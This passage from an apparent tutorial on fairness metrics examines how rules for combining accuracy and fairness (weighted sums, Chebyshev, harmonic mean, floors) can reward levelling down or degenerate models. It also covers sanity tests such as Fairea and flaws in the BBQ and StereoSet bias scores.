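Q scores higher than P if w is below 0.625, and higher than R if w is above about 0.789. No weight meets both conditions, so a developer who tries every possible weight will never find one that gives Q the highest score. On the plot, Q lies below the straight line from P to R. At Q's accuracy of 0.84, the fairness term is 0.85 on the line but 0.80 for Q. A front with a dent like this is called non-convex.

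Wei and Niethammer use a Chebyshev rule instead. It measures how far each term falls short of its best possible value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and judges the model by the larger result. The model with the smallest result wins. If the best possible value is 1 for both terms:

worst shortfall = the larger of w × (1 − accuracy) and (1 − w) × (1 − fairness term)

| Model | Accuracy shortfall × 0.55 | Fairness shortfall × 0.45 | Worst shortfall |
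|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.055 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Q | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| R | 0.110 | 0.0225 | 0.110 |

Q wins with weights of 0.55 on accuracy and 0.45 on fairness, and with any other accuracy weight between 0.50 and about 0.65. The rule can select any model on the Pareto front, whatever the front's shape.

Instead of using Q, the lender could assign each application at random, to P with a probability of 0.4 and to R with a probability of 0.6. On average this mixture is as accurate as Q, and its gap is at most 0.15, compared with 0.20 for Q. The dent in the front therefore matters only to people who object to lotteries, because only they have a reason to prefer Q. Weerts and colleagues hold this objection, and it is a respectable one.

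There is little evidence that the dent matters on real data. Wei and Niethammer trained 1,500 networks per dataset with each method they compared, using fifteen weights and a hundred splits of the data. On census income data with gender as the group, the better version of their approach found 44 models on the front, and an older method found 13. On reoffending data, the figures were 89 and 27. The older method uses a weighted sum, but it also penalizes a different kind of unfairness from the one used in the comparison, so the rule may not explain the difference.

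More direct comparisons find little difference. When Balunović and colleagues switched their method from a weighted sum to Wei and Niethammer's rule on the crime data, the areas under the two trade-off curves were 0.6036 and 0.6051. They judged the weighted sum slightly better overall, and suggest that the front was almost convex and that the randomness of training played a part. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compares a weighted sum with another method that can handle dents, for reducing bias in income predictions. The fronts looked similar, though the weighted sum needed more settings to cover its front. The paper adds that a model that is optimal in training may not be optimal on new data.

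Larger dents occur in other fields. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several objectives, reports that a smoothed Chebyshev rule was the most robust choice on strongly non-convex fronts. It also notes that the rule needs the best attainable value of each term, which is often unknown, so the software has to estimate it during the search. A lender that uses 1 for both terms avoids this estimation, but it may be setting a target that no model can reach.

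The Chebyshev rule also needs weights. *MESD* (2026) uses the rule to combine three terms for credit models. Changing the weights moved the selected model's demographic parity gap from about 0.11 to about 0.02, while AUC hardly changed. Wei and Niethammer instead got almost identical models from many different weights. They also found that the rule often produced models that other models beat, probably because training is never exact.

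Even with exact training, the rule can tie a good model with a worse one. The levelled-down model has the same accuracy as R and a smaller gap, but with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 both have a worst shortfall of 0.110, because accuracy is the weaker term for each. A lexicographic Chebyshev rule breaks such ties in a second step, for example by comparing the total shortfall. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind to balance an organisation's returns against fairness in decisions, such as who gets into a training programme, and fairness in results, such as who finds an internship afterwards.

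### Making compensation harder

A weighted sum lets a very good value on one term make up for a bad value on the other at a constant rate. The harmonic mean makes this progressively harder:

harmonic mean = 2 × accuracy × fairness term / (accuracy + fairness term)

The minimum, which is the lower of the two terms, doesn't allow it at all. This rule ranks models the same way as a Chebyshev rule with equal weights and targets of 1. With 1 − gap as the fairness term, the lender's models score as follows.

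| Model | Weighted sum, equal weights | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.84 | 0.838 | 0.80 |
| Repaired | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.89 |
| Levelled-down | 0.90 | 0.889 | 0.80 |
| Approve-all | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.50 |

The harmonic mean and the minimum both put the repaired model first. Its two terms are almost equal, so its score barely falls when the rule changes, while the levelled-down model's perfect fairness term no longer makes up for its lower accuracy. Under the harmonic mean, the exchange rate is the square of the ratio of accuracy to the fairness term. A point of gap is worth 0.98 points of accuracy at the repaired model, 0.64 at the levelled-down model and 0.25 at approve-all. Multiplying the terms, as StereoSet does in its score for language models, has a similar but weaker effect, giving the repaired model 0.801 and the levelled-down model 0.800.

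These rules don't prevent levelling down. The levelled-down model still has a higher harmonic mean than the baseline. Starting from the baseline, each time the lender refuses a qualified person in group A, the harmonic mean rises, until the gap is 0. The minimum also rises at first, because the baseline's fairness term is lower than its accuracy term, so the minimum reflects the smaller gap but not the lost accuracy. After 23 refusals the two terms meet at about 0.857, and further refusals lower the minimum. If the repaired model weren't available, a lender choosing the model with the highest minimum would refuse those 23 people.

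The problem comes from using the gap as the fairness term, and changing the rule only limits the damage. If the fairness term is instead the worst group's true positive rate, refusing people in group A raises neither the harmonic mean nor the minimum. The minimum also works well with that term because it ranks approve-all last, at 0.50.

The minimum ignores the better term completely, so a model with an accuracy of 0.95 and a fairness term of 0.80 gets the same score as one with 0.80 on both. It also treats an accuracy of 0.80 as exactly as bad as a gap of 0.20, though the lender may never have decided that the two are equivalent. If fairness is the lower term, the score is as noisy as the rate measured on the 100 qualified applicants in group B.

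### Floors and lexicographic order

The lender can require a minimum on one term and then compare models on the other, rather than combining the two. This minimum is easy to explain and to write into a policy. If the term is a gap, where smaller is better, the lender sets a maximum instead.

Suppose the lender chooses the most accurate model with a gap of at most 0.10. This limit excludes the baseline, so the lender chooses the repaired model, which has an accuracy of 0.89. A limit of 0.05 excludes the repaired model too, and the lender chooses the levelled-down model. The stricter fairness requirement has led to a worse model. Hardt and colleagues' method is the extreme case, with a limit of 0, and it led the lender to the same results.

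A limit on the gap also affects how developers change the model. If they can't collect better data on group B, the easiest way to bring the baseline's gap down to 0.10 is to refuse 40 more qualified people in group A, which lowers accuracy to 0.84. Once the model meets the limit, closing the gap further doesn't raise its score.

Setting the floor on accuracy instead would protect the lender in this case. Rahman and colleagues' rule selects the fairest model among those that lose at most five points of accuracy. It would select the repaired model, because the levelled-down one loses eight points. With an allowance of ten points, it would select the levelled-down model.

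Floors on each group's own rate address levelling down directly. If group A's true positive rate must be at least 0.90, the levelled-down model fails regardless of the limit on the gap. But the approve-all model passes, and if the gap must also be 0.05 or less, it is the only model that does. The lender then needs an accuracy floor too, say 0.85, and no model meets all three requirements. The lender learns from this that its present models can't meet its demands, whereas a combined score would still have ranked one of them first.

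With a floor, a tiny difference can decide whether a model passes. If a model's true gap is exactly 0.10, its measured gap will exceed a limit of 0.10 about half the time by chance. But a floor can select a model in a dent in the trade-off curve, which a weighted sum cannot. For example, a limit of 0.20 on the gap rules out P, and Q then beats R.

Lexicographic order goes further and gives one term complete priority. It ranks models by the more important term and uses the other only to break ties. If fairness comes first, the levelled-down model and approve-all tie with a gap of 0, and the levelled-down model wins on accuracy. If accuracy comes first, the repaired model wins. But exact ties are rare, so the second term hardly ever affects the result. When accuracy comes first, for example, a model with an accuracy of 0.891 and a gap of 0.40 would beat the repaired model by making one more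 correct decision in 1,000.

The obvious remedy, treating small differences in accuracy as ties, can produce a circle in which every model loses to another. Suppose three models have accuracies of 0.890, 0.882 and 0.874 and gaps of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the lender ignores differences in accuracy of up to 0.01. The model with 0.882 beats the one with 0.890 because its gap is smaller, and the model with 0.874 beats the one with 0.882 for the same reason. But the model with 0.890 beats the one with 0.874, because their accuracies differ by 0.016, which is more than 0.01. The lender can avoid the circle by choosing the model with the smallest gap among those within 0.01 of the highest accuracy. This rule is again a floor on accuracy, set relative to the most accurate model, and here it selects the model with 0.882.

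The table below compares the rules, with 1 − gap as the fairness term throughout.

| Rule | How far one term can make up for the other | Typical failure | The lender's winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Without limit, at a constant rate | An extreme value on one term hides a bad value on the other, and no weight selects a model in a dent | Levelled-down, with equal weights |
| Harmonic mean | Less and less as the other term gets worse | It still rewards levelling down from the baseline | Repaired |
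| Minimum, or Chebyshev with equal weights | Not at all | It ignores gains on the better term, and depends on comparable scales | Repaired |
| Limit on the gap, then accuracy | Not beyond the limit, freely within it | A strict limit leaves only levelled-down or degenerate models | Repaired with a limit of 0.10, levelled-down with 0.05 |
| Floor on accuracy, then the gap | Not below the floor, freely above it | A loose floor leaves room for levelling down | Repaired if the model may lose five points, levelled-down if it may lose ten |
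| Lexicographic order | Never, except in a tie | A trivial lead on the first term outweighs everything on the second | Levelled-down if fairness comes first, repaired if accuracy does |

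## Testing the score with models that ought to lose

Every measure, weight and rule discussed so far looks reasonable until a particular model exposes its weakness. A developer can look for these weaknesses before using a score to train or rank models, by building a few plainly bad models and checking that they lose. Most such models take minutes to build and need no training.

### Constant and random models

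The simplest bad model gives everybody the same answer. With equal weights, approve-all scores 0.75 for the lender, and so does a model that rejects everybody, because half the applicants are qualified. Both lose to the baseline's 0.84, but a different weight would reverse that. A constant model with accuracy m beats a model with accuracy a and gap g whenever the accuracy weight is low enough:

w < g / (g + a − m)

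For the baseline, the threshold is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.88 − 0.50), or about 0.345. A lender that gave accuracy a third of the weight would prefer approving everyone to using its current model.

A coin flip scores slightly lower than a constant model. Its accuracy is also about 0.50, but chance produces a gap between the groups. With 400 qualified applicants in group A and 100 in group B, the average gap is about 0.045, so the coin scores about 0.73. On a smaller test set the average gap would be larger, even though the coin treats both groups the same way.

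Constant models score much higher when most people have the same true outcome. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the Bank dataset, from a Portuguese bank, where the task is to predict which clients will take up a deposit. The answer is no in 87.3% of cases, so a model that always predicts no has an accuracy of 0.873, a gap of 0 and an equal-weight score of about 0.94. A real model with an accuracy of 0.90 would need a gap below 0.027 to beat it. With a gap of 0.10, the real model would lose at any accuracy weight below about 0.79.

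Half of the lender's applicants are qualified, which may make the test easier for the score to pass than it would be with real credit data. In German Credit, another of the datasets, 70% of people have good credit. If 70% of each group of the lender's applicants were qualified and the baseline kept its true and false positive rates, its accuracy would be 0.872. With equal weights, the baseline would score 0.836 and lose to approve-all, which would score 0.85.

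Part of the trouble is that accuracy starts too high. A developer can rescale it so that the best constant model gets 0:

rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − m) / (1 − m)

On the Bank data, an accuracy of 0.90 then becomes 0.21, which better describes how much the model has learned. Another option is macro-recall, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which is 0.5 for any constant model on any data. Chen and colleagues included it and similar measures because accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than the other.

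Neither change is enough in a weighted sum, because the constant model still gets the full fairness term, which adds 0.5 to its score when the weights are equal. The harmonic mean and the minimum both give the constant model a score of 0 once its rescaled accuracy is 0.

Some fairness measures, such as the difference between the groups' error rates, don't reward constant models. In Adult, a dataset of American incomes, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income, so a model that predicts a low income for everybody is wrong about 31% of the men and 11% of the women, a gap of 0.20. This measure doesn't help the lender, whose groups have equal base rates.

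### Fairea

Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairea*, turned the constant model into a test for methods that claim to reduce bias. Such a method usually costs some accuracy, and the test asks whether it does better than a crude way of giving up accuracy for fairness. It works as follows:

1. Take the original model's predictions and pick 10% of them at random.
2. Replace those predictions with the most common outcome in the data.
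3. Measure accuracy and the gap, and repeat many times to average out chance.
4. Do the same for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, where the model has become a constant one.
5. Plot the results and join them into a line, then see where the bias-reduction method falls.

In the lending example either outcome could serve as the common one. With approvals, the averages are as follows.

| Share of predictions overwritten | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Gap | Accuracy |
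|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

The line is straight, with accuracy falling 1.9 points for each point the gap narrows. Overwriting with rejections would produce the same line, although the lender would then turn away half of the qualified people it now accepts. The choice of replacement answer matters more when one outcome is much more common than the other. The *Fairea* code package includes results for overwriting with all negatives, all positives and random answers. On the Bank data, overwriting every prediction in these ways would give accuracies of 0.873, 0.127 and 0.50 respectively, so overwriting with the most common outcome is the hardest test.

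A method can fall into any of five regions. In *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023) applied the test to six methods on four datasets. The last column shows the average results.

| Region | Accuracy | Gap | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Shrinks | 13% |
| Good trade-off | Falls, but stays above the line | Shrinks | 41% |
| Poor trade-off | Falls below the line | Shrinks | 28% |
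| Inverted | Rises | Widens | 7% |
| Lose-lose | Falls | Widens | 11% |

Hort and colleagues had found worse results for twelve methods. In 15% of cases the trade-off was worse than that of random overwriting, and in 34% the method both reduced accuracy and increased bias.

### Seventeen methods on trial

Chen and colleagues conducted the largest of these early studies. They tested 17 methods on eight tasks from five datasets, using seven types of model, and ran each of nearly a thousand combinations 50 times. They used 11 measures of performance and four of fairness.

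Performance fell significantly in 53% of scenarios. That figure ranged from 42% to 66% across performance measures and was highest for plain accuracy. The methods are meant to improve fairness, but they did so significantly in only 46% of scenarios. The share was 59% for the gap in acceptance rates and 24% for the gap in error rates, the highest and lowest of the fairness measures.

They then applied Fairea, leaving out the gap in error rates because the test doesn't work for it. Overwriting predictions can widen that gap, as the Adult example suggests. Overall, 25% of individual runs were lose-lose. Reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight than others, had the best record, with 27% of runs in the win-win region, 50% in the good region and 12% lose-lose. The worst was a version of calibrated equalized odds, a method that changes some of a trained model's decisions at random.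 Of its runs, 68% were lose-lose and only 13% were win-win or good.

The 25% is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts single runs without testing whether the changes are significant. Even with a method that did nothing, accuracy and the gap would change slightly from run to run. If these chance changes were independent, about a quarter of the runs would be lose-lose and another quarter win-win. Reweighing's 27% of win-wins is therefore less impressive than its low share of lose-lose runs. The 68% is far too high to be due to chance.

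The study also shows that a method that optimises one fairness measure can do much worse when judged by another. Reject option classification changes a model's least certain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. When the method targeted acceptance rates, and Chen and colleagues judged it by acceptance rates and accuracy, only 1.3% of runs were lose-lose. When they judged the same method by its average gap in true and false positive rates, 22.6% were. Across all the tasks and measures, the method that won most often did so in 30% of scenarios.

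How hard the test is depends heavily on the data. Suppose a model on the Bank data has an accuracy of 0.90 and a gap of 0.10. Overwriting all its predictions closes the gap and lowers accuracy by only 2.7 points, or 0.27 points per point of gap. To pass there, a method can lose only a seventh as much accuracy per point of gap closed as it can at the lender. This may be why Chen and colleagues found the worst trade-offs on Bank, and why Nguyen and colleagues put 44% of cases there in the poor region, compared with 6% on Adult. Chen and colleagues attribute their result to the imbalance in the data.

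### Newer comparisons

These studies are several years old, and newer methods do better. *FITNESS* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reported that its method beat the Fairea line in 96.72% of cases. Fairness and performance both improved in only 34.90% of cases, so in most of the method's successes performance fell, but by less than it would have under random overwriting.

A more recent paper, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes a different comparison, between eight traditional methods and eight that use a large language model. The language-model methods turn each row of a table into a sentence and prompt the model for a prediction, usually with some examples. On average, the traditional methods were 11.1% more accurate and between 48.3% and 59.6% fairer, depending on the fairness measure. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model,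 but the pattern held with stronger models.

Earlier papers had reported good results for the language-model methods, and Li and colleagues traced much of the difference to the test data. Those papers had tested on artificial samples with equal numbers of each group and each outcome. Switching from realistic proportions to balanced ones improved the measured fairness of the language-model methods by 36.2% to 138.4%.

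Some of this is probably arithmetic. A model with no errors would have an acceptance gap of 0.20 on Adult and 0 on a balanced sample, because balancing removes the difference in base rates. Balancing also hides how well constant models can score, since predicting a low income for everybody is right about 75% of the time on Adult but only 50% of the time on a balanced sample. A developer should therefore test bad models on data with the same proportions as the real system's data.

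Another useful test is to score an ordinary model that was carefully trained for accuracy alone. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares such models with specialised fairness methods on image and multimodal tasks. The ordinary models often matched the specialised methods and sometimes beat them, and no method was best on every dataset. RandAug, which varies the training images without regard to fairness, improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets. If a fairness method scores much higher than a badly tuned model, the difference may only reflect the tuning.

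### What Fairea misses

The levelled-down model passes Fairea easily, even though it does not help group B. At a gap of 0, the model has an accuracy of 0.80 and Fairea's line has an accuracy of only 0.50, so Fairea places the model in the good region.

Nguyen and colleagues' method searches automatically for models that minimise a weighted sum of bias and error, which is a combined score where lower is better. They report that it repaired 60 of 64 faulty cases, meaning cases that fell below the Fairea line. Some of the 60 may well be real improvements, but a levelled-down model would also have counted as a repair.

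A developer can set a stricter minimum by levelling down on purpose. Suppose the lender takes the baseline and randomly refuses two in nine of the group A applicants it now accepts. On average, this removes 80 qualified applicants and about 9 unqualified ones, which closes the gap and leaves accuracy at about 0.809. Any method that loses more accuracy than this is worse than randomly refusing applicants in the better-served group. The levelled-down model fails this test because its accuracy is 0.80.

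It fails only narrowly, though. A developer who raised group A's cut-off would refuse its least promising applicants first, lose less accuracy than the lottery, and pass. So the stricter line catches levelling down only when it loses more accuracy than it needs to.

### Language models that don't answer

For a language model, the equivalent of rejecting everybody is refusing to answer, or answering "unknown". The problem is easy to see in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a widely used test of social bias. Each of its 58,492 multiple-choice questions about characteristics such as age, race and religion has three possible answers, one of which is some form of "unknown".

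Each question is either ambiguous or disambiguated. An ambiguous question doesn't give enough information to answer it. In an invented example, a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old both ring a help desk, and the model has to say which of them couldn't set up a phone. The right answer is "unknown", and choosing the older caller follows a stereotype. A disambiguated question adds the missing facts. If the older caller wanted a refund and the younger one was struggling with the phone, the right answer is the younger caller, and "unknown" is wrong.

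*Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, by Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), gives the formulas for the bias score:

disambiguated bias = 2 × (biased answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

ambiguous bias = (1 − accuracy on ambiguous questions) × disambiguated bias

Both bias scores run from −1 to 1, or −100% to 100%, and 0 is ideal. The first ignores every "unknown" answer, even when the right answer was obvious. If a model always answers "unknown", this score is 0 / 0, which is undefined, and software that records it as 0 will report that the model has no bias. The model also gets every ambiguous question right. If half the questions are ambiguous, its overall accuracy is 0.50, and with bias recorded as 0, the equally weighted average of accuracy and 1 − bias is 0.75. The model that approves everyone gets the same score in the lending example.

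Yang and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. They tested three models, all now old, with three kinds of prompt meant to reduce bias. The table shows two of the clearest cases. One prompt adds a short phrase to make the model use what it has learned about bias, and the other adds an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model and prompt | Ambiguous: correct | Disambiguated: correct | Disambiguated: "unknown" | Ambiguous bias | Disambiguated bias |
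|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no added prompt | 35.85% | 77.30% | 13.40% | 3.00% | 4.69% |
| Mistral-7B, added phrase | 90.04% | 17.12% | 77.08% | 0.15% | 3.10% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no added prompt | 78.62% | 89.13% | 7.08% | 0.46% | 1.87% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, step by step | 97.96% | 71.45% | 26.83% | 0.03% | 1.49% |

With the added phrase, Mistral-7B became almost useless on questions that had a clear answer. Even when it gave a definite answer, it was wrong 25% of the time, up from 11%. Yet both bias scores improved. If the two kinds of question count equally, its overall accuracy fell only from 57% to 54%, because gains on ambiguous questions made up for most of the losses.

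The problem with the GPT-3.5-Turbo result is harder to spot. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 83.9% to 84.7%, and both bias scores moved closer to 0, so the new prompt would score higher on any weighted sum of the two terms. Whether it is better depends on the questions people ask. For a user whose questions mostly have clear answers, the new prompt is worse, because the model gets 18 percentage points fewer of them right.

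Yang and colleagues also removed the "unknown" option. Llama2-7B-Chat then answered 49.63% of the disambiguated questions correctly and 45.65% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Its accuracy was close to chance, yet its bias score was an almost perfect 0.09%. Random answers follow stereotypes about as often as they go against them, so a model can look unbiased because it can't do the task.

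The team saw similar evasion from three somewhat newer models on another dataset. Current models may be much better at telling ambiguous questions from disambiguated ones, but the bias formula would still exclude their "unknown" answers. A safer accuracy term is the lower of the accuracies on the two kinds of question, which is 0 for a model that always answers "unknown". Mistral-7B drops from 0.36 to 0.17 with the added phrase, and GPT-3.5-Turbo from 0.79 to 0.71 with the step-by-step prompt.

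### A checklist of bad models

The lender can build a stricter score in the same way, by taking the lower of rescaled accuracy and the worst group's true positive rate. The baseline has a rescaled accuracy of 0.76 and a true positive rate of 0.70 for group B, so it scores 0.70. The repaired model scores 0.78, and constant models score 0.

This score still has a weakness, because random approvals can raise it. Suppose the lender approves, at random, 20 of the 120 group B applicants whom the baseline rejects. On average, 5 of them are qualified and 15 will default. Group B's true positive rate rises to 0.75, rescaled accuracy falls to 0.74, and the score rises from 0.70 to 0.74. The lender has learned nothing new about group B, and group B's false positive rate has risen from 0.10 to 0.25. A ceiling on each group's false positive rate, say 0.15, would rule this model out.

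In the table below, the equal-weight score combines accuracy with 1 − gap for the lender and with 1 − bias for BBQ. For BBQ, the stricter score is the lower of the two accuracies.

| Bad model | Score it should get | Equal-weight score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve-all | The lowest on the scale | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reject-all | The lowest on the scale | 0.75 | 0 |
| Coin flip | About the same as a constant model | 0.73 | About 0 |
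| Baseline with half its decisions overwritten by approvals | Well below the baseline | 0.795 | 0.38 |
| Levelled-down | Below the baseline | 0.90 (fails) | 0.60 |
| Baseline plus 20 random approvals in group B | Below the baseline | 0.86 (fails) | 0.74 (fails without the ceiling) |
| Baseline retrained with a different random seed | The baseline's score, give or take chance | Measure it | Measure it |
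| Language model that always answers "unknown" | The lowest on the scale | 0.75 | 0 |
| Language model that picks one of three answers at random | Below any model worth using | 0.67 | 0.33 |

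## Finding what the total hides

Two models that behave very differently can get nearly the same score, even if the score ranks every bad model correctly. To see how they differ, a developer has to break the score down into its accuracy and fairness terms, then by group, and finally by individual answer. StereoSet, a benchmark that measures how strongly language models prefer stereotypes, is a useful example because its creators published enough results to do much of this.

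### Two models with almost the same score

For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) had crowdworkers write 16,995 test items about 321 target words, such as "mother" or "software developer". The words fall into four domains: gender, profession, race and religion. Each item offers three ways to complete or continue a text. One follows a stereotype, one goes against it, and one makes no sense. In a sentence about girls being more ___ than boys, the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish".

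The language-modelling score (lms) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful option above the meaningless one. The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The combined score, ICAT, multiplies the language-modelling score by a fairness term that is 1 at an even split and 0 when the model always chooses the same way:

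ICAT = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

Nadeem and colleagues based the formula on three axioms. An ideal model must score 100. A fully biased model, which always prefers the stereotype or always prefers its opposite, must score 0. A random model, which scores 50 on both measures, must score 50 overall.

These requirements are sensible, but many other formulas meet them too. One replaces the fairness term with 1 − ((ss − 50) / 50)², and another takes the lower of lms and 2 × min(ss, 100 − ss). The table applies all three formulas to the test-set results of the small model RoBERTa-base and an ensemble of three larger models.

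| Model | lms | ss | ICAT | Squared fairness term | Lower of the two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 68.2 | 50.5 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Ensemble | 90.5 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 84.8 | 75.0 |

The near-tie on ICAT, 67.5 for RoBERTa-base and 68.0 for the ensemble, therefore comes from the formula. RoBERTa-base ranks nonsense above meaningful text in 32% of comparisons, and the ensemble does so in fewer than 10%. But the ensemble ranks the stereotype above its opposite in five of every eight comparisons, while RoBERTa-base does so in about half. Someone who needs coherent text would reject RoBERTa-base and someone worried about stereotypes would reject the ensemble, but neither could tell which model to avoid from the ICAT scores alone.

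ICAT also hides the direction of the bias, since a stereotype score of 37.5 counts the same as 62.5. A user therefore needs both terms, the direction of any bias, and the values a random model would get, because guessing looks unbiased here, as it does on BBQ.

### Problems with the terms themselves

Reporting the terms separately doesn't make them valid measures. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined StereoSet and three similar benchmarks. They found that it is often unclear what the benchmarks measure, and that the benchmarks rely on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge some problems of this kind. Their ideal model has no preference between a chef who makes delicious food and one who makes disgusting food, and it must be neutral about some plainly false statements, such as that everyone in Iraq is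 Muslim. All of StereoSet's crowdworkers were in the United States.

Researchers still use ICAT. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports it for three language models, using only the items where the model chooses the next sentence. The main table lists ICAT and the stereotype score but omits the language-modelling score, which readers can calculate from the other two. Llama-3.1-8B has an ICAT of 66.3 and a stereotype score of 49.8, so its language-modelling score must be about 66.6. Nadeem and colleagues reported a language-modelling score of 76.3 on the same kind of item for GPT-2, a far weaker model.

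The scoring method is the likely explanation. Nadeem and colleagues first ranked GPT-2's options by the probability the model assigned to each sentence, and got only 61.5. They then trained an extra component to judge which sentence came next. Al Hakim and colleagues use probabilities, so their accuracy term may reflect the procedure more than the model. The fairness term is also doubtful, because the same Llama model scored 65.1 on CrowS-Pairs, another stereotype benchmark where 50 is ideal.

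### Biases that cancel

The ensemble's ICAT for the gender domain was 66.7. Nadeem and colleagues also published scores for the most and least stereotyped words in each domain. In the gender domain, "grandfather" scored 90.8 and "mother" scored 43.2, which is lower than a random model's 50. The ensemble almost never preferred nonsense about mothers, but it chose the stereotype 77.8% of the time. (Both words come from the development set, which shares no words with the test set, so the 66.7 isn't an average that includes them.)

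An ICAT calculated from average scores can also be higher than the ICAT of every word included. Suppose a model has a language-modelling score of 90 on each of two words, with a stereotype score of 80 on one and 20 on the other. Its ICAT is 36 for each word. But the average stereotype score is 50, so the ICAT calculated from the averages is 90.

A milder version of this happened with RoBERTa-base. Its stereotype score was 53.6 when it filled in a blank and 47.4 when it chose the next sentence, for an average of 50.5. Its ICATs for the two tasks were 66.7 and 61.0, both lower than its total of 67.5. If Nadeem and colleagues had calculated ICAT for each task and then averaged, RoBERTa-base would have scored 63.9 and the ensemble 68.1, giving the ensemble a four-point lead instead of a near-tie.

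Measuring each group's distance from 50 before averaging stops opposite biases from cancelling out, but the average can still hide one group's low score if other groups score high.

### Groups that no single attribute picks out

The lender's term can't cancel in this way, because a gap is never negative. But suppose the lender also records whether applicants live in a town or the country, and a new model accepts these shares of qualified applicants.

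| | Town | Country | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 150 / 200 = 0.75 | 170 / 200 = 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Group B | 50 / 50 = 1.00 | 30 / 50 = 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Everyone | 200 / 250 = 0.80 | 200 / 250 = 0.80 | 0.80 |

The gap in true positive rate is 0 between groups A and B and also between town and country applicants. If the model still rejects 90% of unqualified applicants, its accuracy is 0.85 and its equal-weight score is 0.925, higher than the repaired model's. Yet it rejects 40% of the qualified group B applicants who live in the country. Using the worst group's true positive rate wouldn't reveal this unless the lender counted those applicants as a separate group.

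Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the redrawing of electoral districts for political advantage. In their example, a model accepts only black men and white women, so it accepts half of each race and half of each sex but no black women. This can happen without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2019 follow-up in which common fairness methods often satisfied their constraints on single attributes but violated them for combinations of attributes.

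The lender can easily check four combinations, but ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024, about twice the number of its qualified applicants. Kearns and colleagues therefore search for the worst subgroup, using a measure that depends on the subgroup's size. They define it for acceptance rates and false positive rates. The equivalent for true positive rates is

subgroup disparity = (qualified people in the subgroup / all applicants) × |subgroup's rate − overall rate|

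The weighted shortfall is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 for group B in the country and 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 for group A in town. Weighting by size prevents a handful of unlucky people from dominating the search, but it treats a 20-point shortfall for 50 people as no worse than a 5-point shortfall for 200. The lender should therefore also look at the unweighted rates.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst subgroup is equivalent to learning to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the predictions are clearly more accurate than always guessing the same decision, the people they pick out form a subgroup that the model treats differently. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can solve this problem in every case, but ordinary regression may work well enough in practice.

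Kearns and colleagues tested the method by predicting which of 1,994 American communities had high crime, with subgroups defined by 18 attributes, mostly racial. In each round, one algorithm, the auditor, searched for the subgroup with the worst disparity in false positive rates, and another, the learner, adjusted the model in response. The resulting models reduced the disparity and still made fewer errors than predicting the same outcome for every community. Both disparity and errors were measured on the training data, so the results on new data could be worse.

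The search also needs limits on what counts as a subgroup, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong.

### Ways of averaging

After breaking a measure down by group, people usually want a single number again. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, review the ways of producing one. A developer first chooses what to average, such as each group's rate or its gap from the mean rate. The next choice is how to combine these values across groups. Many methods are versions of the generalized mean:

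M_p = ((v₁^p + v₂^p + … + v_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p increases, the largest values count for more, until only the maximum matters. As p becomes very negative, only the minimum matters.

The choice can determine which model scores higher. Suppose the lender compares the "crossed" model in the table above with a "town-favouring" model that accepts 94% of qualified applicants in town and 66% in the country, in both group A and group B. If both models reject 90% of unqualified applicants, each has an accuracy of 0.85, a gap of 0 between groups A and B, and a combined score of 0.925. In this table, a subgroup's gap is its distance from the mean rate of 0.80.

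| Measure over the four subgroups | Crossed | Town-favouring | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, weighted by size | 0.08 | 0.14 | Crossed |
| Average gap, all subgroups equal | 0.125 | 0.14 | Crossed |
| Quadratic mean of the gaps (p = 2) | 0.146 | 0.14 | Town-favouring |
| Largest gap | 0.20 | 0.14 | Town-favouring |
| Highest rate minus lowest | 0.40 | 0.28 | Town-favouring |
| Lowest rate | 0.60 | 0.66 | Town-favouring |

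Han and colleagues recommend the lowest rate if the main concern is how each group fares, and gaps or ratios if the main concern is inequality between groups. The lowest rate suits the lender and ranks the town-favouring model first, but a 28-point gap between town and country would be hard to defend.

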